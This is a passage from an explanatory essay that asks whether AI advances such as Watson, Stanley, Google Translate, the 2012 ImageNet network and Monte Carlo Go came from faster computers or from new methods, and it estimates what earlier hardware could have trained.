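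The share of drivable ground wrongly marked as an obstacle fell from 12.6 to 0.002 percent, a factor of 6,300. The share of off-road ground marked as an obstacle hardly changed, from 22.6 to 22.0 percent, so the new test was still detecting obstacles.

The lasers covered only about 22 metres ahead, which was enough for 25 miles per hour. The team thought it needed 35 to finish in time, so it added a camera. The software learned the colours of the patch of ground that the lasers had just shown to be safe and searched for the same colours further away, often out to 70 metres. It could adapt from tarmac to grass in less than a second. If it found no clear path within 40 metres, the car slowed to 25.

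Much of Stanley's software rested on older ideas. It tracked the car's position with a filter published in 1997 and grouped colours with a technique the team cites from a 1973 textbook. Other researchers had built road-finding programs by the early 1990s. But the laser test and the use of laser data to train the camera software were new, and Stanley depended on both.

Processors improved about 6.5-fold between 2000 and 2005, so matching Stanley's three race computers would have taken about twenty desktops from 2000. Those would not have fit in the back of the Volkswagen, but a van could have carried them, or the car could have driven more slowly and needed fewer. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, later led Google's driverless-car project.

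### Phone assistants and Google Translate

Of the AI products of 2011, speech recognition on phones best fits the claim that old algorithms were running on faster computers. Siri grew out of a DARPA-funded project at the research institute SRI, and Apple built it into the iPhone in October 2011. Google had offered voice search on phones since 2008.

In both cases, the phone sent a recording to a data centre, where the same kind of statistical recogniser as in the NIST tests turned it into text. Google used the text as a search query. Siri matched it to a task such as setting an alarm, picked out details such as the time, and passed them to the right program.

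Researchers had used this kind of recogniser since the 1970s and had found better ways to train it by 2004, but neural networks did not replace its models of speech sounds in these products until after 2011. The $50 program that Kurzweil described in 2001 already took continuous dictation on a desktop computer. A data centre of 2000 could therefore have run a basic voice search for fewer users. But those users would not have had phones with fast data connections, and Google would not have had the recordings of millions of spoken queries that it later used for training.

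Google Translate is a more mixed case. Its method in 2011 was statistical. To translate a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e with the largest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor is the probability that someone would write e in English, which the program estimates from word sequences in a large collection of English text. The second is the probability that f is the French for e, which it estimates from documents that exist in both languages. Suppose that f is "la maison bleue". The second factor might be 0.3 for "the house blue" and 0.2 for "the blue house". But if "the blue house" is 100 times as common in English, it wins easily. (These numbers are invented.)

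In his 2016 Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross dates the idea behind Google's 2005 translation breakthrough to 1988. IBM's early versions translated word by word, which fails when a phrase means something different from its separate words. Around 2003, researchers switched to translating whole phrases. One of them, Franz Och, also published a way to tune a system directly for a higher BLEU score, then went to work on translation at Google. The working method Google used in 2005 was therefore about two years old, although the original idea was seventeen years old.

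Google's system also drew on more than 1.8 trillion words and punctuation marks of web and news text. At six characters each, that is about 11 terabytes, enough to fill some 270 disks of 40 gigabytes, which was a good size for a desktop computer in 2000. A search company at the time could have afforded the disks, and could certainly have run a smaller version of the system, but it would have had to invent phrase-based translation or wait for others to do so.

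### The ages of algorithms and data sets

Wissner-Gross was making a broader point. He listed six AI breakthroughs and worked out how old the main algorithm and the main data set were at the time of each:

| Breakthrough | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of data set (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue's chess win, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's translation system, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
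| Watson, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet's image recognition, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

He suggested that AI had been waiting for data, and that the algorithms for the next breakthroughs might already be sitting in the literature.

The dates support this less well than they seem to. In five of the six cases, he describes the algorithm as a "variant" of an older one and gives the older one's age. But he dates data by the version the developers used. He lists Watson's data set as one year old because its sources had been updated in 2010, though one of them, Wikipedia, was by then nine years old. If he also dated algorithms from their latest revision, they would look young too.

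An product's algorithm age also depends on which algorithm counts as the main one. For Watson, he chose the 1991 mixture-of-experts method, which helped inspire the step that combines the scores. Brown and colleagues found that replacing this whole step with a very simple one lowered accuracy by only 4.4 points, compared with 21.1 for removing the evidence scorers. Watson's algorithm would be 30 years old if he had chosen the text-matching algorithm of 1981, and three if he had chosen the learning technique of 2008.

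Suppose we date the algorithms in the last four entries by the version the developers used. Phrase-based translation was then about two years old and Watson's design about four. GoogLeNet's network design came out in the same year as its result, and DeepMind had first published its Atari method two years before. The algorithms' average age is 2 years, compared with 1.75 for the four data sets. This method has the opposite bias, because the final version of anything is nearly always recent. Still, it shows that the sixfold gap between algorithms and data depends mostly on how the algorithms are dated.

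The speech entry is also wrong. Wissner-Gross says that recognition of spontaneous speech reached human level in 1994, using recordings of people reading newspaper articles aloud. Reading aloud is not spontaneous speech, and the error rate on telephone conversations was still 43 percent in 1995.

Some of the data sets were also the tests used to measure the breakthrough. Nobody could have beaten a record on the Atari collection before the collection existed, so the gap between data set and breakthrough could only be short. He also lists only successes, and to show that data was the limit, he would need to count large data sets that brought no breakthrough. By his method, chips would look like an even more important limit than data, because developers usually buy recent ones, as with Watson, whose chips were about a year old.

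His hypothesis may still be partly right. Kinect and Google Translate both depended on training sets far larger than earlier ones. PIQUANT is a counterexample because it couldn't find answers that were in its library.

### The verdict

| System | Core ideas date from | New in the 2000s | On machines of 2000? | Mainly old algorithms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | 1981–2008 | Design that combines and tests many methods; Wikipedia | Right answers, but far too slowly | Old ideas, new working method |
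| Phone speech | 1970s | Better training; recordings of users; delivery by phone | Yes, for fewer users | Yes |
| Kinect | 1980s–2005 | Body-part labels; artificial training pictures; cheap depth camera | Possibly, at low resolution | Old ideas, new working method |
| Google Translate | 1988 | Phrase-based translation; web-scale text | A smaller version | Partly |
| Desert-race cars | 1973–1997 | Laser test that allows for drift; camera taught by lasers | With more computers or at lower speed | Old ideas, new working method |

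The critics of 2011 had a good case that the ideas were old, since all five systems drew heavily on work published before 2000. They were right that the working methods were old for phone speech, half right for translation, and wrong for Watson, Kinect and Stanley. Those three teams had older methods available or compared their systems with them. The older methods answered 13 percent of the clues on Watson's task, took 40 seconds to process a picture on Kinect's, and marked an eighth of the clear road as obstacles on Stanley's. Faster computers would have helped with the delay on Kinect's task, but the other two failures needed better software.

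## Could the neural networks of 2012 have worked years earlier?

The best evidence that AI advanced by running old algorithms on faster computers came in 2012, when a neural network whose core methods dated from the 1980s won the main contest in recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin. If only slow computers had prevented such a network from working earlier, hardware alone would explain the most important AI advance of the period. The network's developers recorded the training time, the amount of data and the effect of many of the new parts, which makes it possible to estimate when such a network could first have worked.

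### What the network does

The winner was a convolutional network, which takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel and colour. Its first layer has small filters, each a grid of weights covering perhaps 11 by 11 pixels. The program places a filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the results. A high total means the patch contains the filter's pattern, such as an edge or a spot of colour. The program then slides the filter along and repeats the calculation. An activation function converts each total into the output of one artificial neuron. These outputs form new grids. The next layer's filters detect combinations of patterns in those grids, and the last layers compute a score for each category.

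Using the same filter across the whole image greatly reduces the number of weights. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017; a reprint of their 2012 paper with new remarks at the beginning and end) describes a network whose first layer has 96 filters, with about 35,000 weights in total. Connecting every one of the 150,528 input numbers separately to every one of the 290,400 neurons in that layer would require 44 billion weights.

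The weights start as random numbers, so the first scores are meaningless. For each training picture, the program calculates the error by comparing the scores with the correct label. It then uses backpropagation, working from the last layer to the first to compute how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. If raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.002, the slope is 0.2, and the program lowers that weight by a small fraction of 0.2. The backward pass gives the slopes for all 60 million weights and takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards, whereas testing the weights one at a time would take 60 million runs per picture.

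Several people worked out backpropagation in the 1970s and 1980s. A 1986 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues popularised it, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Convolutional networks date back to a Japanese design from 1980, and by 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues were training one with backpropagation to read handwritten postal codes.

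### The network of 1989 on a modern laptop

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's postal-code reader, a network with 9,760 weights that learned from 7,291 pictures of digits. Training had taken three days on a Sun workstation in 1989. It took 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, about 3,000 times as fast. The original pictures seem to be lost, so he used digits from MNIST, a later collection of handwritten digits, and shrank them to the same size. His copy misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

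Karpathy then kept the same network size and training pictures but updated the methods. A newer error measure and a newer rule for adjusting the weights reduced the mistakes from 82 to 72. Shifting the training pictures by up to a pixel, to add variety, reduced them to 43. Adding dropout and the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, reduced them to 32. Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step so that the network can't depend on any one of them. ReLU is an activation function that outputs zero for a negative total and the total itself otherwise.

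He also enlarged the training set about sevenfold. The numbers of misread digits were:

| | 7,291 training pictures | 50,000 training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 82 | 54 |
| Methods of 2022 | 32 | 24 |

The laptop's speed alone did not improve accuracy, because the old program makes the same mistakes at any speed. New methods alone removed about 60 percent of the mistakes and would have lengthened the 1989 training only from three days to almost twelve. More data alone removed about a third of the mistakes, but the training went through 50,000 pictures a hundred times. That was 30 times as much work as the original training, so the Sun computer would have needed about three months.

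The 60 percent is probably a little high, since Karpathy chose his changes with decades of hindsight and while watching the test score. He also ran out of easy improvements, and concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make more progress. Recognising speech or photographs takes a much larger network than recognising the ten digits.

### Training networks with many layers

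Networks with many layers were also hard to train. As the error signal passes backwards, each layer multiplies it by the slope of the activation function, which is never more than 0.25 for the S-shaped function common at the time. After seven layers the signal has shrunk by a factor of at least 4^7, or about 16,000, unless large weights make up for it, so the first layers hardly learn.

In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues found a way around this called pretraining. The program trains one layer at a time, without labels, to capture the patterns in its input. Backpropagation then starts from the resulting weights, so the first layers already detect something useful and need only small corrections.

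Pretraining was slow. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, listed recent networks with 1.6 to 3.8 million weights and wanted to train one with 100 million. They moved the work to an Nvidia GTX 280 graphics card. For a layer with 45 million weights, the card processed a million examples in about 29 minutes, while a dual-core processor took more than a day. Training time for a four-layer network with 100 million weights fell from several weeks to about a day.

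Raina and colleagues' largest speedup was about 70-fold, more than the chips alone can explain. In Intel's tests, the same card multiplied matrices 3.9 times as fast as four cores, so it should have been about eight times as fast as two. They used a well-tuned matrix program on the ordinary processor, so the rest of the gap probably came from other steps, such as drawing random numbers, and from how well each program used memory.

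A year later, a Swiss group showed that a network could perform well without pretraining. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained plain networks, without convolutional filters, on MNIST, using small random starting weights and ordinary backpropagation. Before each pass through the data, the program stretched, rotated and distorted all 60,000 pictures, so the network rarely saw the same one twice. Their best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights, and it misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The best earlier results were 39 errors for a pretrained convolutional network and 40 for one trained on distorted pictures.

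A lead of four digits could easily be luck, but the result is strong evidence that a simple old method could match the complicated new ones if it had enough computing time. Training took 114.5 hours on a GTX 280, which ran backpropagation 40 times as fast as the group's ordinary processor. The processor would have needed about six months, and a desktop computer from 2000 roughly six years. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". However, the method for distorting the pictures was fairly recent, as it came from a 2003 paper.

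A smaller success was possible much earlier. Some of their networks got below 1 percent error in less than two hours on the graphics card. The same training would have taken about 80 hours on their processor and five or six weeks on a desktop computer from 2000.

### Speech recognition

Neural networks improved speech recognition before they transformed computer vision. Hinton's slides *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets* (2015) describe a 2009 pretrained network that identified the sounds in sentences read aloud with an error rate of 23.0 percent. The best earlier result was 24.4 percent, which required averaging several models.

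The larger gains came on telephone conversations. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, kept the rest of the recogniser but replaced its statistical models of speech sounds with a deep network. On one set of calls, the word error rate fell from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. Yu, Seltzer and colleagues (2013), in *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, report a fall from 23.6 to 17.0 percent on the Switchboard half of the 2000 test, after training on 309 hours of calls. They also varied the shape of the network:

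| Model of speech sounds | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Older statistical model | 23.6% |
| 1 layer of 2,048 neurons | 24.2% |
| 1 layer of about 16,000 neurons | 22.1% |
| 2 layers of 2,048 | 20.4% |
| 3 layers of 2,048 | 18.4% |
| 5 layers of 2,048 | 17.2% |
| 9 layers of 2,048 | 17.0% |

A speech recognition network with one layer, which is easy to train, did slightly worse than the method it was meant to replace. Making that layer eight times as wide reduced the error rate by only about two points, while adding a second layer of the original width reduced it by nearly four. Running the shallow networks of the past on faster computers would therefore have improved speech recognition only a little. Researchers had to make the networks deeper, and the deeper networks used pretraining.

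The older model in this comparison was weaker than the leading system in the original contest of 2000, which had an error rate of 19.3 percent on the same recordings. Yu and colleagues had used a simplified recogniser that made a single pass and did not adjust to the speaker's voice. With that adjustment, the older model's error rate was 20.4 percent and a seven-layer network's was 16.4 percent, so the network's advantage shrank from 28 percent fewer errors to 20 percent. That was still a large improvement by the standards of the field. Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, put the total improvement by then at over 40 percent for recognisers without such adjustment, and called it arguably the largest gain from any single technology in speech recognition.

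### The image contest of 2012

The contest used part of ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web that paid workers had labelled online. It provided 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories and allowed programs five guesses per picture. The program by Krizhevsky and colleagues, then at the University of Toronto, was wrong on 15.3 percent of the test pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the second-best entry.

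The 15.3 percent error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger ImageNet collection of 15 million pictures. Five networks trained only on the contest's pictures had a combined error rate of 16.4 percent, and a single one had a rate of about 18.2 percent, still 30 percent fewer errors than the runner-up. The single network trained for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards.

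In a 2013 email that Grace quotes, LeCun wrote that the winners had used "my good old convolutional net trained with backprop (and a few tricks)". He credited their success to a "ridiculously efficient" GPU program, which let them train a model in about a week and spend eight months trying out improvements. Eight months is enough time for about forty such runs in sequence, but on a machine fifty times slower, it would not have been enough for one.

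LeCun had a reason to stress the method's age, since it was his. But Krizhevsky and colleagues also traced their network to those of the 1980s. They wrote that their experiments suggested it would improve if they simply waited for faster GPUs and larger data sets.

The "few tricks" differ a good deal in importance. Krizhevsky and colleagues measured several of them:

- ReLUs let a smaller test network reach a given training error in a sixth of the passes. A ReLU's slope is 1 wherever its total is positive, so the error signal does not shrink as it goes through. They wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks otherwise.
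- Dropout doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network substantially overfitted, meaning that it learned quirks of the training pictures that did not carry over to new ones.
- Random crops and mirror images multiplied the training set by 2,048, though many of the copies were nearly identical. Without them, overfitting would have forced the group to use a much smaller network.
- Evening out the brightness of neighbouring neurons' outputs cut the error rate by 1.2 points, and letting the areas that the network summarises overlap cut it by 0.3.

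The last two hardly mattered. On the pictures from the 2010 contest, the network's error rate was 17.0 percent, and without those two it might have been about 18.5 percent. The best published result from anyone else was 25.7 percent. ReLUs and methods against overfitting mattered much more, because they determined how large a network the group could train and use. The starting weights were just small random numbers, with some constants set to 1 so that many ReLUs would begin with positive totals.

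Krizhevsky and colleagues did not use unsupervised pretraining, the breakthrough of 2006. By 2015 Hinton was describing it in his slides as unnecessary for getting deep networks to train, though a great help when labelled examples are scarce. Pretraining had helped researchers get started with deep networks, especially for speech, but the lack of it had not delayed image recognition.

A Google project from the same year, described in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012), trained a network with a billion connections on 16,000 processor cores for three days, mostly without labels. Grace gives its accuracy as 15.8 percent on about 20,000 ImageNet categories. The Toronto network, with one more layer, got 32.6 percent right on about 10,000 categories. The Toronto network's test was easier, so the scores aren't directly comparable,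 but having far more hardware did not guarantee a better result.

### Hinton's list

Hinton's slides also list four things that had really been wrong with backpropagation in 1986:

1. The labelled data sets were thousands of times too small.
2. The computers were millions of times too slow.
3. Researchers chose the starting weights badly.
4. They used the wrong activation function.

In an earlier version, the online lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, he had said that computers were thousands of times too slow and data sets hundreds of times too small. His numbers are evidently loose, but they can be checked against LeCun's network. Running that network once on a picture takes about 128,000 arithmetic operations, and training on the picture takes three times as many because of the backward pass. Over 167,693 presentations of a picture, training took about 64 billion operations.

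The Toronto network needs about 1.43 billion operations per picture, and it went through 1.2 million pictures 90 times:

3 × 1.43 billion × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.6 × 10^17 operations

That is about 7 million times as much computation as in 1989, which fits Hinton's "millions". The 2012 network used 165 times as many pictures, each with nearly 600 times as many numbers, so "thousands" is a fair middle figure for the data. Its training would have taken nearly 60,000 years at the pace of the Sun workstation, which took three days to do 64 billion operations.

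Two items on the list concern methods, and inventing them did not require fast computers. Researchers could have written down the ReLU in 1986. But they would have had a hard time finding out which activation function works best in a large network without being able to train one, and switching to ReLUs alone made no substantial difference in Karpathy's tiny network.

### Training the 2012 network on older machines

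Dividing the same total by a machine's speed at this kind of work gives a rough training time. The two graphics cards used in 2012 did 4.6 × 10^17 operations in about 5.5 days, or 970 billion per second, which is 31 percent of their theoretical maximum.

For 2000 there is an unusually good measurement. A research group trained a neural network on a cluster of 196 Pentium III processors at 163 billion operations per second, or 0.83 billion for each processor. One of those processors would have needed

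4.6 × 10^17 ÷ 0.83 billion ≈ 560 million seconds, or about 18 years.

The fastest desktop chips sold that year might have halved this.

In 2006, the quoted speeds were 25.6 billion operations per second for a dual-core processor and 240 billion for a graphics card. It is reasonable to assume that programs would have reached about a third of those speeds, as they did in 2012.

| Machine | Operations per second | Training time |
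|---|---|---|
| One processor, 2000 | 0.83 billion | 18 years |
| 196 processors, 2000 | 163 billion | 33 days, plus communication |
| Dual-core desktop, 2006 | 8.5 billion | 1.7 years |
| One graphics card, 2006 | 80 billion | 67 days |
| Two graphics cards, 2012 | 970 billion | 5 to 6 days |

The speedup that Cireşan and colleagues measured is a check on the desktop figure. Their card was 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. If a GTX 580 was about twice as fast as their card, the two GTX 580s used in 2012 equalled 160 ordinary processors, and one processor would have taken 160 × 5.5 = 880 days, or 2.4 years. The two estimates are close enough to trust the answer to within a factor of two or three.

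The shorter times in the table are optimistic for other reasons. The network updated its weights after every 128 pictures, or about 840,000 times. Sending 60 million weights once over an office network carrying 100 million bits per second takes about 19 seconds. Communication alone would therefore have taken the cluster of 2000 about six months, unless its owners had found a way to update less often. Graphics cards of 2006 had about half a gigabyte of memory, while the Toronto network filled two 3-gigabyte cards. Before CUDA, programmers would also have had to write the whole program as drawing operations.

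All of these times also depend on the researchers already having the methods of 2012. With the older activation function, training might have taken six times as many steps, though leaving out dropout would have halved that number. The graphics card of 2006 would then have needed about 200 days, and the resulting network would have overfitted.

### What was missing at each date

In 1989, lack of computing power was by far the main obstacle to recognising photographs, and no other improvement would have mattered without more of it. It was not the main obstacle to reading digits, because LeCun could have more than halved his errors with better methods on the computer he had. Collecting more digits would also have helped.

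By 2000, a researcher with one desktop computer still could not have trained the network, but a well-funded laboratory that owned a cluster like this one, which had cost about $151,000, could perhaps have finished a run within the year. It could not have tried forty versions, as the Toronto group did. It would also have had no suitable pictures. Labelled image collections held tens of thousands of pictures until the end of the decade, and even 1.2 million were too few for this network without dropout and random crops.

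Speech and printed text, by contrast, already had large labelled collections. The group with the cluster trained its network on 9 million examples of printed Japanese characters, and researchers had been working with the Switchboard calls since at least 1995. Recognisers usually cut sound into 100 slices a second, so the 309 hours of calls come to about 111 million examples. Training a network of 45 million weights takes about six operations per weight for each example, or 3 × 10^16 operations for one pass through the calls. The cluster could have done that in about two days, ignoring communication time, while one of its processors would have needed more than a year. The obstacles for speech in 2000 were therefore the price of computing and the lack of a reliable way to train deep networks. Pretraining provided such a method in 2006.

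In 2006 a graphics card could have trained the image network in a few months, with a lot of awkward programming. The main thing missing was the labelled pictures. Work on ImageNet began that year, according to VentureBeat, and its creators published it in 2009. Krizhevsky and colleagues later called it "the essential missing ingredient", though they also said the early networks had needed far more computation. ImageNet would have been hard to build much sooner, because it depended on photographs people had put on the web and on an online market for small paid tasks.

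The Toronto network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 could probably have won in 2010, when the chips and pictures it needed were already available. The first contest took place that year, and the winner's error rate was 28.2 percent on the pictures where the Toronto network later reached 17.0 percent. Researchers could buy graphics cards perhaps half as fast as those of 2012 and program them with CUDA, and Hinton's group published its work on ReLUs the same year. Dropout came only in 2012, so researchers in 2010 would still have had to find out how to stop a very large network from overfitting. They would also have had to write a fast program and believe that the attempt was worth months of work, which most vision researchers doubted. Before about 2009 the network would have had no ImageNet to learn from, and before about 2006 almost nobody could have afforded the computers to train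 it.

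## Why did faster chips not turn into better AI by themselves?

A program ran between 17 and 170 times as fast on a desktop computer from 2010 as on one from 2000, depending on how much of its work could run in parallel. Yet parsers and academic search programs improved little over the decade, and progress in speech recognition probably slowed after 2004. Researchers have offered four explanations. More compute may bring only small gains, many methods may have had no use for it, the extra compute may have come in a form that suited only some methods, or programs may have lacked data to learn from. All four could be true, with different explanations applying to different fields.

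### Small gains from each doubling

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and compute in five fields. In each, performance rose by a roughly fixed step every time compute grew tenfold:

gain = step × log₁₀(speedup)

A hundredfold speedup therefore buys two steps. The next two steps take another hundredfold, or 10,000 times the original compute.

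| Task | Step for 10 times the compute | Gain from 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 484 points, enough to score about 94% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 492 points |
| Three-day temperature forecast | Error falls by 0.33 °F | Error falls by 0.66 °F |
| Predicting protein shapes | 6.7 points out of 100 | 13.4 points |
| BP's success in finding oil offshore | 43 percentage points | 86 percentage points |

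The last row shows that these lines can't go on forever, since no company can strike oil more than 100 percent of the time.

A much faster computer can look only slightly further ahead in chess, because the possibilities multiply with each move. If each player has ten moves to consider, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. A hundredfold speedup therefore adds only two moves. Weather models divide the air into blocks, and halving the size of the blocks in each dimension takes eight times the computation, so a computer 100 times as fast can make them only about 4.6 times smaller in each direction.

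Thompson and colleagues also report that compute explains 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings and 49 percent in Go. The chess figure exaggerates hardware's contribution. Programmers were improving their software over the same decades, as the Swedish ratings show, and comparing ratings with compute alone cannot separate the two effects. Thompson and colleagues support their causal claim with experiments, such as forecasters running a model for twice the usual time to see whether the forecast improves, and with the huge sums that organisations paid for bigger machines. This is good evidence that compute helps, but it doesn't show how much of the historical gain came from compute. The protein estimate is weaker still, because only five systems had usable figures.

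More data brings diminishing returns too. *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Moore, 2003) used published results for recognisers that transcribed broadcast news. In one experiment, the word error rate was 26.4 percent after training on 8 hours of speech, 24.3 percent after 28 hours and 21.0 percent after 140 hours. The error rate fell by about 4.3 points for each tenfold increase in training data. At that rate, it would still be about 12 percent after 14,000 hours, a hundred times as much speech.

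Moore extended such lines and estimated that errors would approach zero only after 600,000 to 10 million hours of speech, depending on the experiment. He roughly estimated that a ten-year-old has heard 10,000 hours.

The extrapolation depends heavily on the choice of curve. Each tenfold increase in training data could instead remove about 17 percent of the remaining errors, rather than a fixed number of percentage points. That curve also passes within half a point of all five measurements in the experiment. But to reach an error rate of 5 percent, the recogniser would need about 700,000 hours on Moore's line and nearly 9 billion on the other curve.

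Moore didn't expect anyone to collect that much speech. He concluded that the field needed a different approach that would change how quickly errors fell as training speech was added. Neural networks later cut the error rate on telephone calls from 23.6 to 17.0 percent with the same 309 hours of training speech. If the older method's error rate fell by 4.3 points for each tenfold increase in training speech, as it did for news, that method would have needed roughly thirty times as many recordings to match this improvement.

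Diminishing returns can explain why a hundredfold speedup looked unimpressive, but not why a field would stand still while its computers kept doubling in speed. The gain from each doubling depends on the method.

### Go programs before and after 2006

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. Chess programs searched through possible moves and judged the resulting positions with a quick formula, such as counting the pieces left on each side. Neither part worked well in Go. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) gives about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess. Without shortcuts, looking one move further takes about 200 times as much work, so even a computer 100 times faster couldn't do it in the same time. The number of stones is also a poor guide to who is ahead, and the best quick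 formulas judged positions about as well as a beginner.

Programmers therefore wrote down what good players know. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) lists the usual ingredients: several thousand hand-made patterns, rules for recognising safe groups of stones, a book of openings, special searches for captures, and a shallow search of the whole board that considered few moves. With the same patterns, a faster computer made the same mistakes sooner, although the extra speed had some value because programmers used part of it for more tactical searches.

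Go programs also improved. A program given a 17-stone head start first beat a strong young player in 1991. By 1997, a head start of 11 stones was enough. That is an improvement of about one stone a year, the same pace Grace found over three decades.

The Monte Carlo method replaces the quick formula with statistics. To judge a move, the program plays the game to its end many times, choosing moves largely at random, and counts how often it wins, so it never has to judge an unfinished position. The precision grows with the square root of the number of games. Coulom's slides, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, note that an estimate accurate to 0.01 takes about 10,000 games. A computer 100 times as fast makes the estimate ten times as precise in the same time.

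Bernd Brügmann wrote such a program in 1993. It was much weaker than the hand-coded ones, and in another set of slides Coulom, in *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go*, describes it as "not taken seriously". It had no way to concentrate on the best replies. In 2006 Rémi Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, combined random games with a search tree in his program Crazy Stone. Programs of this kind repeat four steps until their time runs out:

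1. Descent: starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising moves through a tree of positions it has stored.
2. Roll-out: when it leaves the tree, it finishes the game with quick, partly random moves.
3. Update: it adds the result to the record of every stored position it passed through.
4. Growth: it adds the first new position to the tree.

Crazy Stone had its own rule for choosing promising moves. A simpler one, which other researchers published the same year, gives each move the score

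W/N + C × √(ln T / N)

where W is the number of wins in the N games that tried the move, T is the number of games played from that position, and C is a constant. Suppose that move A has won 60 of 100 games and move B has won 5 of 10. If C is 0.5, A scores 0.60 + 0.11 = 0.71 and B scores 0.50 + 0.34 = 0.84. The program tries B next, because ten games are too few to dismiss it. As the games add up, the bonus shrinks and the program spends most of its time on the best moves. Extra speed always has a use here, since the tree can grow deeper where it matters.

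Coulom tested Crazy Stone on a small board against GNU Go, a free hand-coded program that needed only about 22 seconds per game. Crazy Stone won 25 percent of its games with 4 minutes per game, 32 percent with 8 minutes and 36 percent with 16. Part of that rise could be luck, because each match had only 100 games and the margins of 4 to 5 points that he labels 95 percent intervals are really single standard errors. In a more convincing experiment from 2008, which Grace reproduces, each doubling of compute added around 100 Elo points to the program MoGo, and less at the top of the range.

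A desktop computer in 2006 was about eight times faster than one in 2000, or three doublings. At 100 rating points per doubling, Crazy Stone would have been about 300 points weaker on the older machine, and even in 2006 it lost most of its games to GNU Go. Someone who had invented the method in 2000 might well have dropped it as a failure.

On the full board, the strongest hand-coded programs had ranked at 6 kyu on a popular Go server. By about 2011 the program Zen ranked at 4 dan, nine ranks higher and in the top 5 percent of the server's players. One rank is worth about one stone, so the programs were improving by about two stones a year, twice the earlier pace. Some of the improvement came from bigger machines, since programs on the server could use any hardware, but those machines would have done little for the hand-coded programs.

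### Kernel methods

In the 2000s, many computer vision researchers used kernel methods, which classify a new example by measuring its similarity to training examples. The best known is the support vector machine. Training a basic support vector machine requires a table of the similarities between every pair of examples. For 10,000 pictures, the table has 100 million entries and takes up 400 megabytes at four bytes each. For the 1.2 million pictures of the ImageNet contest, it has 1.44 trillion entries and takes up nearly 6 terabytes.

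Training time typically grows between the square and the cube of the number of examples, so a computer 100 times as fast can handle only 4.6 to 10 times as many in the same time. But one pass of backpropagation takes time proportional to the number of examples, so a neural network of fixed size could learn from 100 times as many.

The training time of kernel methods did not hold back vision for most of the decade, because the data sets were small. The PASCAL contest of 2009 had 7,054 training pictures, which a kernel method could handle easily. The ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011 avoided the problem by using linear support vector machines, whose training time can grow in proportion to the data. But a linear method can only add up weighted measurements, so all the sophistication had to be in the hand-designed descriptions of the pictures.

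### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton drew a general rule from work on chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He argued that researchers plan as if computing power will stay the same, so they build human knowledge into their programs. This helps at first, but the approach later levels off and is overtaken by a general method that can use far more computation. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

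The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had moved to designing the networks and labeling the training sets. A convolutional network applies the same filters across a whole picture because its designers know that objects can appear anywhere in it. He wrote that learning this from examples would multiply the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

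Brooks is right that the network's design mattered. In the Toronto network of 2012, sharing filters cut the number of weights in the first layer more than a millionfold, and faster chips would have taken decades to make up the difference. But Sutton had already allowed for convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", so the two disagree less than their titles suggest. The remaining question is which kinds of knowledge keep a method from improving with more compute. A list of Go patterns may limit a method in this way, but a rule that objects can appear anywhere does not.

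Sutton's statement that efforts to use human knowledge "proved irrelevant, or worse" is too strong even for Go around 2010. MoGo used expert patterns to help choose its random moves. Couëtoux and colleagues wrote that, on large problems, such knowledge mattered much more than the formula for balancing familiar and untried moves.

Speech recognition also fits Sutton's argument less neatly than he suggests. Statistical recognisers had beaten hand-written rules decades before 2000, and by his account they used more computation. Although these methods were general and learned from data, their progress still slowed after 2004, until researchers replaced their models of speech sounds with neural networks.

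### Speed that suited only some methods

After about 2004, most of the new speed came from extra cores and graphics chips. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network, for which most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989. Ordinary processors, however, fetched data from memory too slowly for the large matrix multiplications that deep networks need.

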